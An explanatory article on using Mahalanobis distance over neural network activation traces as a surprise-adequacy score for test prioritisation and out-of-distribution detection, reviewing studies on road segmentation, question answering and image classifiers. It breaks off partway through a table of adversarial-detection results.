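# Mahalanobis distance on neural network activations: test surprise scores and out-of-distribution detectors

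## What do these scores measure?

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a dataset, relative to the spread of the data. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936 for comparing measurements of skulls. Researchers now apply it to the internal values of neural networks to measure how unusual an input is compared with the network's training data. Software testers use this score to choose and judge test inputs, and machine learning researchers use it to detect inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain.

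Out-of-distribution detectors are needed because an ordinary classifier cannot decline an input. A network trained to classify pictures of food will also give a selfie a food label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and a more serious one, a self-driving car that should hand control back to the driver when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training data.

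### Hidden layers and activation traces

A neural network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron combines the outputs of the previous layer using weights learned in training, applies a simple function to the result and passes on a single number, its activation. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph. The output layer gives the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that separates faces from cars, in which the early hidden layers detect edges and colours and the late ones combine these into noses, eyes, wheels and headlights.

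An activation trace is the vector of values that a chosen set of neurons takes when the network processes one input. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced the term. If the chosen layer has three neurons and a photograph produces the activations 0.2, 0 and 1.7, its trace is the point (0.2, 0, 1.7) in a three-dimensional space. Recording the trace takes almost no extra computation, because the network already computes these values to produce its output. Testers usually restrict the trace to one layer to keep the later calculations manageable.

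The training data thus form a cloud of points, one for each input, and a new input adds another point. Each score below measures how far that new point lies from the cloud. Raw pixels would work poorly in place of traces, because shifting a photograph slightly to one side changes nearly every pixel but not the content.

### Why code coverage has no direct counterpart

Test adequacy is how well a set of tests reveals faults. For conventional software, a popular measure is code coverage, the degree to which the tests execute the program's source code (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019, *Machine Learning Testing*). If a program crashes only inside a branch that it enters for one particular value, a test suite that never enters the branch cannot find the crash, but a coverage report will show that the branch was never run.

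A neural network has no such branches. Its code performs much the same long series of multiplications and additions for every input, and what the network has learned is in the weights. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tried, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a set threshold for at least one test input.

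Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) point out in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* that researchers rarely know what an individual neuron does, so it is hard to say what a tester gains by increasing neuron coverage. Neuron coverage is also counted over a whole set of inputs, so it gives little help in deciding which of two inputs is the better test. Zhang and colleagues cite initial experiments in which Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in it.

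### Surprise adequacy

In 2018, Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the count with surprise adequacy (SA), a family of scores for how far an input's activation trace lies from those of the training data. The assumption is that a network errs more often on unfamiliar inputs, so a tester should look for faults there.

"Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy" argues that a good test input is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". Near copies of the training data reveal little, because the network already handles them well. A picture of a traffic sign lies very far from the training data of an animal classifier, but it is not a useful test because the classifier isn't meant to handle traffic signs.

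The 2018 paper defined two scores. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy is the negative logarithm of an estimated density,

LSA(x) = −log f(a(x)),

where a(x) is the activation trace of input x and f is a kernel density estimate, a smooth function that results from placing a small bell-shaped bump on every training trace and averaging the bumps. The score is high where training traces are sparse.

Distance-based surprise adequacy is a ratio of two ordinary straight-line distances,

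DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(t₁)‖ / ‖a(t₁) − a(t₂)‖,

where t₁ is the training input nearest to x among those that the network puts in the same class as x, and t₂ is the training input nearest to t₁ among those in any other class. The score is high when x lies far from its own class in comparison with the gap between classes.

DSA needs classes, so it does not suit a network that predicts a continuous value such as a steering angle. LSA works for both regression and classification. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues also calculate LSA class by class, using only the training inputs that share the new input's predicted class, because an image can be unusual for a cat without being unusual in the training data as a whole.

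### Out-of-distribution inputs

Machine learning researchers started from a different concern, how a network behaves after its release. Yang and colleagues define out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as detecting test samples that come from a different distribution than the training data. The difference can be a semantic shift, where the input belongs to a category missing from the training data, or a covariate shift, where the category is familiar but something else has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives a bicycle as an example of semantic shift for a system with no bicycle category, and familiar objects at night as an example of covariate shift.

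The distinction affects what a detector should do. When the bicycle appears, every label available to the network is wrong. At night the right label is still available, and developers generally want the network to predict it. For this reason, according to Yang and colleagues, most OOD research aims to detect semantic shift. They make an exception for high-risk work such as classifying medical images, where it may be wiser to reject any input that deviates from the training data. They also count adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, as covariate shift. Tests of surprise scores often use these images.

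A typical OOD benchmark takes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tests how well a score separates the CIFAR-10 test images from pictures of house numbers in another collection, SVHN. Anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection are much the same problem and differ mainly in the set-up.

### Three uses of a novelty score

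A surprise adequacy score measures how unusual an input is. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) describes three uses for it: judging a test suite, choosing inputs for further work and raising an alarm in operation.

The spread of the scores is what matters when judging a test suite. Kim and colleagues measure this spread with surprise coverage. They divide the range of scores into equal intervals and calculate the share of intervals that contain at least one test input. Suppose a tester divides the range from 0 to 2 into four intervals, and the suite's inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2. The inputs fall into two of the four intervals, so surprise coverage is 50%. The tester has to choose the upper limit because scores can in principle be arbitrarily high.

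Unlabelled images are often easy to collect, but a person has to supply the right answer before anyone can tell whether the network got it wrong. Test prioritisation orders the inputs so that those the network probably misclassifies are labelled first. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) uses surprise adequacy to give each input a numeric score for this purpose. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) treats the task together with active learning, in which the newly labelled inputs are used for further training. For prioritisation, only the order of the scores matters, and a good order puts the misclassified inputs first.

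In operation, a monitor calculates a score for each incoming input and, if the score exceeds a threshold, sends the input to a human or triggers a safe fallback. The calculation must be quick, and each false alarm causes an unnecessary review or fallback.

A score that works well in one of these roles may not work well in another. A high novelty score may be right for a night-time photograph, but sending the photograph to a labeller wastes their time if the network already labels it correctly. An ordinary photograph of a husky may produce activations close to those of the training data, and the network may still classify it as a wolf.

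### The Mahalanobis distance

LSA and DSA use the individual training traces to score an input, while the Mahalanobis distance uses only the mean and covariance of those traces.

For a single neuron, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between its activation and the average. If the neuron's activation averages 5 over the training data with a standard deviation of 2, then an activation of 9 has a distance of 2.

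With two neurons, the relation between them also matters. The mean μ is now a point whose coordinates are the two neurons' averages. The covariance matrix Σ is a 2×2 table with each neuron's variance (its standard deviation squared) on the diagonal and their covariance, which measures how they vary together, off the diagonal. Suppose μ is (0, 0), both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8. The covariance is then also 0.8, and when one neuron's activation is above its average, the other's usually is too.

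Now compare the points (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both are 1.41 from the mean in Euclidean terms, that is, by ruler. In each of them, moreover, each neuron taken alone is just one standard deviation from its average. But (1, 1) follows the pattern of the data, and (1, −1) breaks it. The Mahalanobis distance picks up the difference:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication yields a single number. In this example the inverse has 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 off it. For a point (u, v) the formula reduces to

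D² = (u² + v² − 1.6uv) / 0.36.

At (1, 1) this gives 0.4 / 0.36, or about 1.11, and the distance is its square root, about 1.05. At (1, −1) the product uv is negative, so the last term increases the total instead of reducing it. This gives 3.6 / 0.36, or 10, and a distance of about 3.16, three times that of the first point.

The cloud is a narrow ellipse along the rising diagonal, with a standard deviation of 1.34 along that diagonal and 0.45 across it. Dividing the Euclidean distance of 1.41 by each of these again gives 1.05 for (1, 1) and 3.16 for (1, −1). In any number of dimensions, the inverse divides by the spread in each direction, so a step counts for more where the data vary little. Multiplying by Σ instead would reverse the order of the two points, giving 1.90 for (1, 1) and 0.63 for (1, −1). If the neurons were uncorrelated and had unit variances, both distances would be 1.41.

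If the cloud is Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, points at equal Mahalanobis distance have equal probability density. In the example, a Gaussian cloud would be about 85 times as dense at (1, 1) as at (1, −1). One can also calculate the distance for a cloud of another shape, but points at equal distance may then have different densities.

Mahalanobis Distance based Surprise Adequacy (MDSA), a score used in software testing, is the Mahalanobis distance from an input's activation trace to the mean of the training traces. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) bases its detector on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

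### Measuring how well a score works

Researchers evaluate a detector by scoring a mix of normal inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, and abnormal ones. Suppose twenty normal inputs receive the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five abnormal inputs receive 12.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. The example has 100 such pairs. The abnormal input that scores 12.5 outscores 12 normal inputs, the next two outscore 18 and 19 of them, and the last two outscore all 20. The abnormal input therefore scores higher in 89 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100% and a random one 50%, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural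 Networks* (2016) explains. The same measure works for test prioritisation if misclassified inputs replace abnormal ones.

An AUROC below 50% means that the score tends to rate abnormal inputs as more normal than the normal ones. Kim and colleagues obtained 37.96% in their 2023 study when they applied LSA to one layer of a network for handwritten digits, with adversarial images as the abnormal inputs. The choice of layer can affect the AUROC considerably. Weiss and colleagues cite a case from the 2018 paper in which switching layers within the same network lowered it from 0.99 to 0.82.

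The other common measure is the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR). OOD researchers generally treat normal inputs as the "positive" ones, so the TPR is the share of normal inputs that the detector accepts, and the TNR is the share of abnormal inputs that it rejects. TNR at 95% TPR is therefore the share of abnormal inputs rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. In the example, a threshold of 19 accepts 19 of the 20 normal inputs and rejects three of the five abnormal ones (those at 19.5, 25 and 30), so the TNR is 60%. Some papers, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), instead report the false positive rate at 95% TPR, which is the share of abnormal inputs accepted, here 40%.

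The two measures can differ widely. If all five abnormal inputs scored 18.5, the AUROC would rise to 90% because each would score higher than 18 of the 20 normal inputs, but a detector with a threshold of 19 would flag none of them.

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cautions that AUROC can also mislead when normal and abnormal inputs differ greatly in number. Test sets usually contain equal numbers of both, which is rare in real operation. If ten of 10,000 inputs are abnormal, the detector with 95% TPR and 60% TNR catches six of the ten and raises about 500 false alarms.

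## How do software testers use Mahalanobis distance to score surprise?

Software testers took up the Mahalanobis distance in 2020 because LSA was too slow for the amount of data a car maker collects. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) studied a network that Hyundai Motor Company had trained to recognise objects in road images. They wanted to find out which new images a person still needed to label by hand, and they introduced MDSA to score the images in a reasonable time.

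Labels are expensive here because the task is semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class such as road, lane or vehicle to every pixel. A person labelling an image has to colour in each object. Hyundai keeps its own costs confidential, so Kim and colleagues used the public prices of Google's labelling service, which then charged $0.87 per segment per worker. An image in the Hyundai data has five to ten segments. With three workers per image to guard against mistakes, labelling one second of video (24 frames) costs roughly $300 to $600.

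### Why a mean and a covariance replaced the density estimate

LSA scores a new trace by comparing it with every stored training trace and adding up the results, so each score takes about ten times as long to compute if the training set is ten times as large.

MDSA replaces the stored traces with a summary. For each class c, the software calculates the mean μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c of the training traces once, inverts the matrix and keeps the result. The score of a new input x is then

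MDSA(x) = √( (a(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (a(x) − μ_c) ),

where a(x) is the activation trace of x and c is the class that the network predicts for it. Kim and colleagues count five elementary matrix operations per score, and this number stays the same however large the training set is.

The memory saving is less clear-cut, because a covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of neurons. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella use 60,000 training images of handwritten digits and traces of 1,600 neurons. Storing all the traces takes 96 million numbers. One covariance matrix takes 2.56 million, and ten of them, one for each digit, take 25.6 million. With 6,000 neurons, the ten matrices would need as much space as the traces.

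The software still has to process the training data once to calculate the mean and covariance. Weiss and Tonella point out that it can do this on a stream of traces without storing them, or on a sample.

MDSA describes the cloud of activations using only a mean and a covariance, so it treats the cloud as an ellipse and misses any curves or separate clumps that a density estimate could capture.

### From pixels to an image score

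The Hyundai network takes an image of 512 by 336 pixels and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 42 positions, each with a vector of learned features. It classifies these positions and then enlarges the grid of class scores to the original image size. This is a problem for sorting the traces by class, because the human labels cover 172,032 pixels while the network has feature vectors for only 2,688 positions.

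Kim and colleagues solved this by also enlarging the grid of features, using the same algorithm that the network applies to the class scores. Each pixel then has its own feature vector, which is its activation trace. This vector corresponds to the last layer before the output in an ordinary classifier, as if the network were classifying each pixel separately.

To model normal traces, they first drew 10,000 random images from the training data and sampled 100 pixels of each class from each image. Many images lack some classes, so this gave between 265,000 and a million traces per class. They then drew 10,000 of these traces for each class and calculated the mean and covariance from them. They built the density estimates for LSA from samples of the same size.

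The software runs the network on each new image and samples 1,000 pixels from each predicted class. It scores each pixel against the mean and covariance of its predicted class, then averages the pixel scores to get the image's score for that class. An image has one score for road, another for vehicles and so on.

Some classes belong together, such as white, blue and yellow lanes. To get one score for all lanes in an image, Kim and colleagues converted each class score into a number of standard deviations above or below the average for that class, then averaged the results over the classes that appear in the image. If the score for white lanes is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the score for yellow lanes is 0.5 above its own, the lane score is 1.

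Averaging the pixel scores can hide a small patch of very unusual pixels in a large and otherwise ordinary road surface. Kim and colleagues describe the averaging as a simplification for immediate industrial use and suggest that later work look at the whole distribution of pixel scores. They also produced heatmaps that show engineers where in the image the high scores are.

The pipeline also depends on the network's own predictions. If the network classifies all of a car's pixels as road, the pipeline scores them as road. The image may then get a higher road score, but the missed car doesn't affect the vehicle score.

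### Speed, and agreement with LSA

In a simple timing test with 10,000 stored traces per class, the LSA code processed about 249 pixels per second and the MDSA code 54,980, about 220 times as many. The ratio depends on the sample size because LSA slows down as more traces are stored. On common image benchmarks, the difference is much smaller.

MDSA, the faster score, ranked the images in almost the same order as LSA. Kim and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation exceeded 0.98 for every class and group of classes.

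They then tested whether the network does worse on images with high scores. The standard measure of quality in segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and labelled regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If both regions have 100 pixels and share 80, the IoU is 80 / 120, or 0.67. A useful surprise score should correlate negatively with IoU.

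| Class or group | Test images | LSA and IoU | MDSA and IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | −0.715 | −0.718 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | −0.592 | −0.608 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.639 | −0.556 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.500 | −0.456 |
| Void | 1,058 | −0.214 | −0.224 |

Kim and colleagues expected a weak correlation for the void class, which covers everything outside the road and has no consistent appearance. For the other classes, the correlation between MDSA and IoU ranges from −0.456 to −0.718, so images with high MDSA scores tend to have worse segmentations, though there are many exceptions. For vehicles, MDSA ranks account for only about 31% of the variation in IoU ranks (0.556 squared), compared with 41% for LSA.

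Kim and colleagues conclude that MDSA can replace LSA. The table supports this for road and road markers, but for vehicles MDSA is clearly the weaker score. A gap of this size is possible even though the two scores rank the images very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Vehicles are also among the objects that are most dangerous for a self-driving car to miss.

The images with the highest scores showed shadows with complicated patterns, several vehicles at once, or strong headlights at night, while those with the lowest scores showed mostly empty road. An engineer could use the scores to plan what to film next without needing any labels.

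### How much labelling can a tester skip?

If the network handles unsurprising images well, a tester can leave them unlabelled and accept the network's segmentation as correct, but will then miss some errors. Hyundai had labels for all 2,186 test images, so Kim and colleagues could simulate this and count the missed errors.

They skipped labelling the images with the lowest MDSA, in increasing numbers, and called a skipped segmentation bad if its IoU was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a tester could skip up to half of the labelling, and for each of vehicles, lanes and road markers, fewer than 5% of the skipped images would have a bad segmentation. When the tester skipped 40% of the images, the average IoU for vehicles in those images was almost 0.9.

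The baseline for these figures is the share of skipped images that would have bad segmentations if a tester skipped images at random. The right-hand end of each curve shows this baseline, because there the tester skips every image and the share is the average for the whole test set. The scale of the plot for the 0.5 threshold ends at about 20%, so at most about a fifth of randomly skipped images would have bad segmentations, and perhaps far fewer for some classes. MDSA may well do better than that, but part of its low error rate comes from the network being right on most images.

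The result also depends on the IoU below which an output counts as bad. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since a region that covers only two-thirds of a labelled region of the same size reaches it. Kim and colleagues tried thresholds up to 0.9, and the number of missed errors rose with each increase. Their conclusion that a company can skip 30% to 50% of its labelling with negligible loss of accuracy thus holds for a loose standard of quality. They recommend a pilot study with labelled images to decide how much labelling to skip for each network.

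### Retraining on surprising images

Surprising images might also be the most useful ones to add to the training data, because they show the network something unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues tested this on a second, larger collection of road images. They trained a base network on 16,750 images and set aside another 24,898 that contained vehicles. They then added some of the set-aside images to the training data, choosing them from the 30% with the highest surprise scores, from the 30% with the lowest, or at random. They tried three sizes for each kind of selection and trained one network for each size. The table gives the average IoU for vehicle bodies on 10,000 test images. The base network reached 0.3831.

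| Images added | High scores | Low scores | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | **0.4329** | 0.4305 | 0.4246 |
| 3,375 | 0.4253 | **0.4397** | 0.4269 |
| 5,025 | 0.4392 | 0.4359 | **0.4417** |

Every addition of images improved the result by at least 0.04. How the images were chosen mattered much less, with a difference of at most 0.0144 between the best and worst selections of the same size. Choosing high-scoring images worked best for the smallest addition, low-scoring images for the middle one, and random images for the largest. The same choices worked best for the vehicles' wheels, which were a separate class, but this is not independent confirmation because the figures come from the same ten networks.

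Training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on identical data can differ in accuracy. With only one run per setting, it is impossible to tell how much of the differences in the table comes from this randomness. One comparison suggests that randomness could explain most of them. Doubling the number of high-scoring images from 1,675 to 3,375 lowered the IoU from 0.4329 to 0.4253, although more training data of the same kind should not normally lower it.

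Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that high scores help when only a few images can be added, and that variety among the new images matters more when many are added. MDSA does not measure that variety because it compares each new image with the old training data, not with the other new images. Several frames from the same few seconds of video could therefore all have high scores and add almost the same information. The explanation is plausible, but confirming that the pattern is real would take repeated training runs.

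### One mean for all the data, or one per class

The Hyundai score needs classes because it measures the distance to the mean of the predicted class. Seah Kim and Shin Yoo also presented MDSA as a new score in 2020, in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Question Answering*, but they calculated a single mean and covariance from all the training data. Yoo also co-wrote the Hyundai study, which Jinhan Kim led. Both papers cite the detector of Lee and colleagues.

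Kim and Yoo tested the score on BiDAF, a network that takes a Wikipedia paragraph and a question about it, and picks out the phrase that answers the question. This task has no classes. BiDAF also produces one vector for each word, so longer paragraphs have longer traces, but calculating a covariance matrix requires traces of the same length. Kim and Yoo therefore averaged the word vectors in each paragraph, which they admit loses information.

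They calculated the mean and covariance from 87,599 training questions and scored 10,570 test questions. BiDAF answered 27 of the 100 questions with the highest MDSA exactly right, compared with an average of 44.6 for 100 questions drawn at random. It answered 31 of the top 100 correctly when the same traces were ranked by LSA, and a difference of four questions could easily be chance.

Further down the ranking, the score was much less informative. Over the whole test set, MDSA averaged 3,971 for wrongly answered questions and 3,723 for correctly answered ones, with a standard deviation of over 2,000 within each group. A tester could use the score to find a small number of difficult questions, but it gives little indication of whether the answer to a typical question is right.

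Because different papers use the name MDSA for different calculations, the terminology of *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* is useful. Weiss and Tonella add PC for "per class" and an extra M for "multimodal", and define four variants:

| Name | Groups of training traces | Mean and covariance for a new trace |
|---|---|---|
| MDSA | one group for all traces | the same for every input |
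| PC-MDSA | one group per predicted class | those of the predicted class |
| MMDSA | clusters found by an algorithm | those of the nearest cluster |
| PC-MMDSA | clusters within each predicted class | those of the nearest cluster in the predicted class |

In these terms, the question-answering score is plain MDSA. The Hyundai score is PC-MDSA, except that Kim and colleagues grouped the training pixels by human label instead of by the network's prediction. All four variants use the same formula and differ only in which training traces are used to compute the mean and covariance.

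### Several clusters within one class

A single mean can be misleading when the traces form separate clumps. Suppose one neuron's training activations fall into two equally large groups, one around 0 and the other around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 5 and the overall standard deviation is about 5.1. A new activation of 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, although almost no training data are near it. An activation of 10, which is typical, has a distance of 0.98. If each group has its own mean and standard deviation, the activation of 5 is at distance 5 from both groups, and the activation of 10 is at distance 0 from the group around 10.

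*Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models* (Kim and Yoo, 2021) reports signs of such clumps in language networks. ("Multimodal" here means having several peaks, not combining text and images.) Kim and Yoo projected activation traces onto a plane and coloured them by class. The traces of an image classifier formed one cluster per class, while those of a network that labels names in news articles formed several separate groups within the same class. Kim and Yoo suggest that language may produce more complicated clouds because words are discrete and their meaning depends on context.

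The multimodal score MMDSA uses k-means clustering to group the training traces. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each trace to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its traces, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The software then calculates a mean and a covariance matrix for each cluster. To score a new input, it finds the cluster closest to the input's trace and calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the trace to that cluster.

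The user has to tell k-means how many clusters to look for. Kim and Yoo choose the number with the silhouette index, which compares two average distances for each trace. A is the distance to the other traces in its own cluster, and B is the distance to the traces in the nearest other cluster. The index is

(B − A) / max(A, B).

If A is 2 and B is 8, the index is 0.75. A value close to 1 means the trace fits its cluster well, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster. Kim and Yoo calculate the average index for different values of k and keep the k with the highest average. Because B does not exist when there is only one cluster, this procedure cannot choose k = 1, even if the traces form a single cluster.

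They also proposed a multimodal version of LSA, called MLSA. It replaces the many small bumps of the kernel density estimate with a weighted sum of a few Gaussian distributions, each with its own mean and covariance. The score is still the negative logarithm of the density.

### Do the clusters help?

Kim and Yoo compared the scores on nine language networks. They sorted the test inputs by score and calculated accuracy on a growing set of inputs, once starting with the least surprising and once with the most surprising. If a score works, accuracy starts high and falls in the first case, and starts low and rises in the second.

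The ordinary single-mode scores were good enough when the network's task was to classify whole texts, such as film reviews, except on a dataset with five grades of sentiment, where the network's accuracy was only 44.6%. Kim and Yoo suspect that training traces are not a reliable standard of comparison when a network has learned its task so poorly.

The ordinary scores did worse on the task of recognising names. In one network, MDSA did not separate easy from difficult names of organisations, and for some other combinations of network and name type, LSA ranked the easy inputs as more surprising than the difficult ones. Kim and Yoo report that the multimodal versions did better in many cases, but both examples they highlight for this task compare MLSA with LSA. They show the results as curves and do not give a number for the size of the improvement.

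In question answering, MDSA did not distinguish easy from difficult questions for BiDAF, and MMDSA reduced the problem without solving it. In 2020, by contrast, the 100 questions with the highest MDSA were clearly harder for the same type of network. But Kim and Yoo used a different trained copy of BiDAF in the later study, and they changed the trace from an average over the paragraph to the vectors for the first and last words of the answer. The choice of trace may therefore matter as much as the choice between one cluster and several.

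Weiss and Tonella compared the per-class variants by training 100 networks on each of four datasets, three of images and one of film reviews. Each dataset had an ordinary and a corrupted test set. They used each score to order the test sets and measured how early the misclassified inputs appeared. Random order gives about 50%, and higher is better. Clustering within the classes (PC-MMDSA) gave worse results than PC-MDSA on all eight test sets. The figure fell from 89.86% to 79.94% on ordinary handwritten digits and from 65.78% to 60.43% on ordinary film reviews. The smallest loss was 0.39 percentage points, on corrupted pictures of clothing.

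Weiss and Tonella nevertheless conclude that multimodal scores can improve on single-mode ones, based on MLSA, which beat LSA on seven of the eight test sets. But in their results, the multimodal version of the Mahalanobis score generally did worse than the single-mode version.

The loss may come from having too little data per cluster, although Weiss and Tonella did not test this. The digits dataset has about 6,000 training images per class, and each trace covers 1,600 neurons. A covariance matrix has an inverse only if it is computed from more traces than there are neurons. Dividing a class into four equal clusters would leave about 1,500 traces in each, which is too few. Even with two clusters, the estimates would be noisier than for the whole class.

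## Is the Mahalanobis score faster and more stable than earlier surprise scores?

In the Hyundai study, MDSA scored pixels about 220 times as fast as LSA, but that test used 10,000 stored traces for every class. In 2023, Kim and colleagues timed the scores on a wider range of networks. Five classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes). The other two, Dave-2 and Chauffeur, predict a car's steering angle from camera images.

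The table gives the run time in seconds with the full training set. The second column is the average number of training traces in each class. The steering networks have no classes, so for them the column gives the size of the whole training set, and DSA does not apply.

| Network | Traces per class | LSA | DSA | MDSA | LSA time / MDSA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 84.38 | 494.33 | 7.76 | 10.9 |
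| SVHN | 7,300 | 324.80 | 1,804.53 | 15.55 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 88.51 | 432.23 | 25.57 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 26.89 | 332.65 | 20.29 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,300 | 16,276 | – | 15,304 | 1.1 |
| Dave-2 | 101,396 | 67.97 | – | 0.08 | 850 |
| Chauffeur | 101,396 | 91.81 | – | 0.14 | 656 |

MDSA was the fastest score on every network, but on ImageNet LSA took only 6% longer.

### Where the time goes

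A rough count of the arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Suppose each class has n training traces and each trace has d neurons. To score one input, LSA compares its trace with all n traces of the predicted class, which takes at least n × d multiplications. MDSA multiplies the trace by a d × d matrix, which takes about d². LSA therefore needs at least n/d times as many multiplications as MDSA. This ratio is about 39 for MNIST, with 5,000 traces per class and 128 neurons, and about 8 for CIFAR-100, with 500 traces per class and 64 neurons. DSA is slowest because it also searches the other classes for its second neighbour.

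The measured ratios for the classifiers are smaller than n/d because the run time includes work that both scores share, mainly running images through the network. The timings for the two steering networks probably leave this step out, because no computer of the kind that Kim and colleagues used could run 100,000 camera images through a network in 0.08 seconds. If so, their ratios of 850 and 656 compare only the time spent calculating the scores.

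On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that recording the traces of the training images took 67% and 72% of the run time. If the first figure is for LSA and the second for MDSA, recording took about 11,000 seconds for each, which makes sense because both scores use the same traces. The rest of the run would then have taken about 5,400 seconds for LSA and 4,300 for MDSA, so MDSA saves only about a fifth of the time even when the shared work is excluded.

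The tester does most of this work only once per network, but has to record all the traces again after retraining because the activations change. Kim and colleagues note that this makes surprise scores inefficient for networks that change often.

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* gives independent timings on MNIST, where MDSA took 60 seconds, LSA 152 and DSA 1,060. MDSA was 2.5 times as fast as LSA, compared with 10.9 times in the other study. The traces here had 1,600 neurons instead of 128, and with about 6,000 traces per class, the ratio n/d falls to 3.75. MDSA's speed advantage over LSA should therefore be smaller on large layers.

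DSA is slow partly because of how it was programmed. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the original code to process many inputs at once, spread them over several processor cores and run each input through the network once instead of twice. On a desktop computer, DSA's time for 10,000 MNIST images fell from 132 seconds to 4, while LSA's stayed at 12. These times exclude preparation, such as fitting the density estimate. The faster version of DSA also needs a lot of memory. Weiss and Tonella calculate that eight parallel processes, each comparing 32 inputs with 60,000 traces of 1,600 neurons, could need more than 98 gigabytes at once.

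### Building the covariance matrix costs more than inverting it

Kim and colleagues also give a theoretical analysis of MDSA's speed. With N training traces of d neurons each, building the covariance matrix takes about N × d² steps, because every trace contributes one product for each pair of neurons. Inverting the matrix takes about d^2.373 steps with the best algorithm they cite. They argue that inversion is the slower step for complex networks because d^0.373 is "typically" greater than N.

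None of the networks they tested comes close to meeting this condition. Their ImageNet network has 76,267 neurons, and 76,267^0.373 is about 66. The training set has 1,281,167 images, so building the matrix would take about 19,000 times as many steps as inverting it, even if the trace included every neuron. A network with 50,000 training images would need about four trillion neurons to meet the condition.

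The algorithm behind the exponent 2.373 is also mainly of theoretical interest. Ordinary software inverts the matrix in about d³ steps, so inverting it takes more steps than building it once d exceeds N. But a covariance matrix built from fewer traces than neurons has no inverse. Therefore, whenever MDSA works without some repair to the matrix, building the matrix takes more steps than inverting it, apart from constant factors.

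The error doesn't affect the main claim, since scoring a new trace still takes about d² steps regardless of N. But it matters for planning the preparation, which takes time proportional to the number of training images. The ImageNet timings are consistent with this, since MDSA took 7,737 seconds with half the training data, or 51% of the time it took with all of it.

### Does the faster score give the same results?

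MDSA can replace LSA or DSA only if it ranks inputs in a similar order. On Hyundai's images, its rank correlation with LSA was above 0.98. In the 2023 study, it was 0.94 on SVHN and CIFAR-100, 0.88 on Chauffeur, 0.85 on CIFAR-10, 0.73 on Dave-2 and 0.67 on MNIST. With DSA, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.85 on three of the classifiers but 0.23 on CIFAR-10, where a tester who switched from DSA to MDSA would pick largely different images. Kim and colleagues still recommend MDSA as the default because it is the fastest and all the correlations are positive.

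Kim and colleagues created adversarial images with five methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel slightly, in the direction that increases the network's error. Two of the methods are variants of the basic iterative method (BIM), which does this in many small steps. Variant A stops as soon as the network gives a wrong answer, and variant B continues to the last step. JSMA changes the few pixels with the most influence on the answer. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

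They turned each score into a detector by fitting a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the scores of 1% of the images, then tested the detector on the other 99%. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for two of the datasets, with scores computed from all 128 neurons of the chosen layer.

| Attack | MNIST: LSA | MNIST: DSA | MNIST: MDSA | CIFAR-10: LSA | CIFAR-10: DSA | CIFAR-10: MDSA |
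|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.86 | 98.95 | 82.64 | 60.65 | 71.09 | 65.28 |
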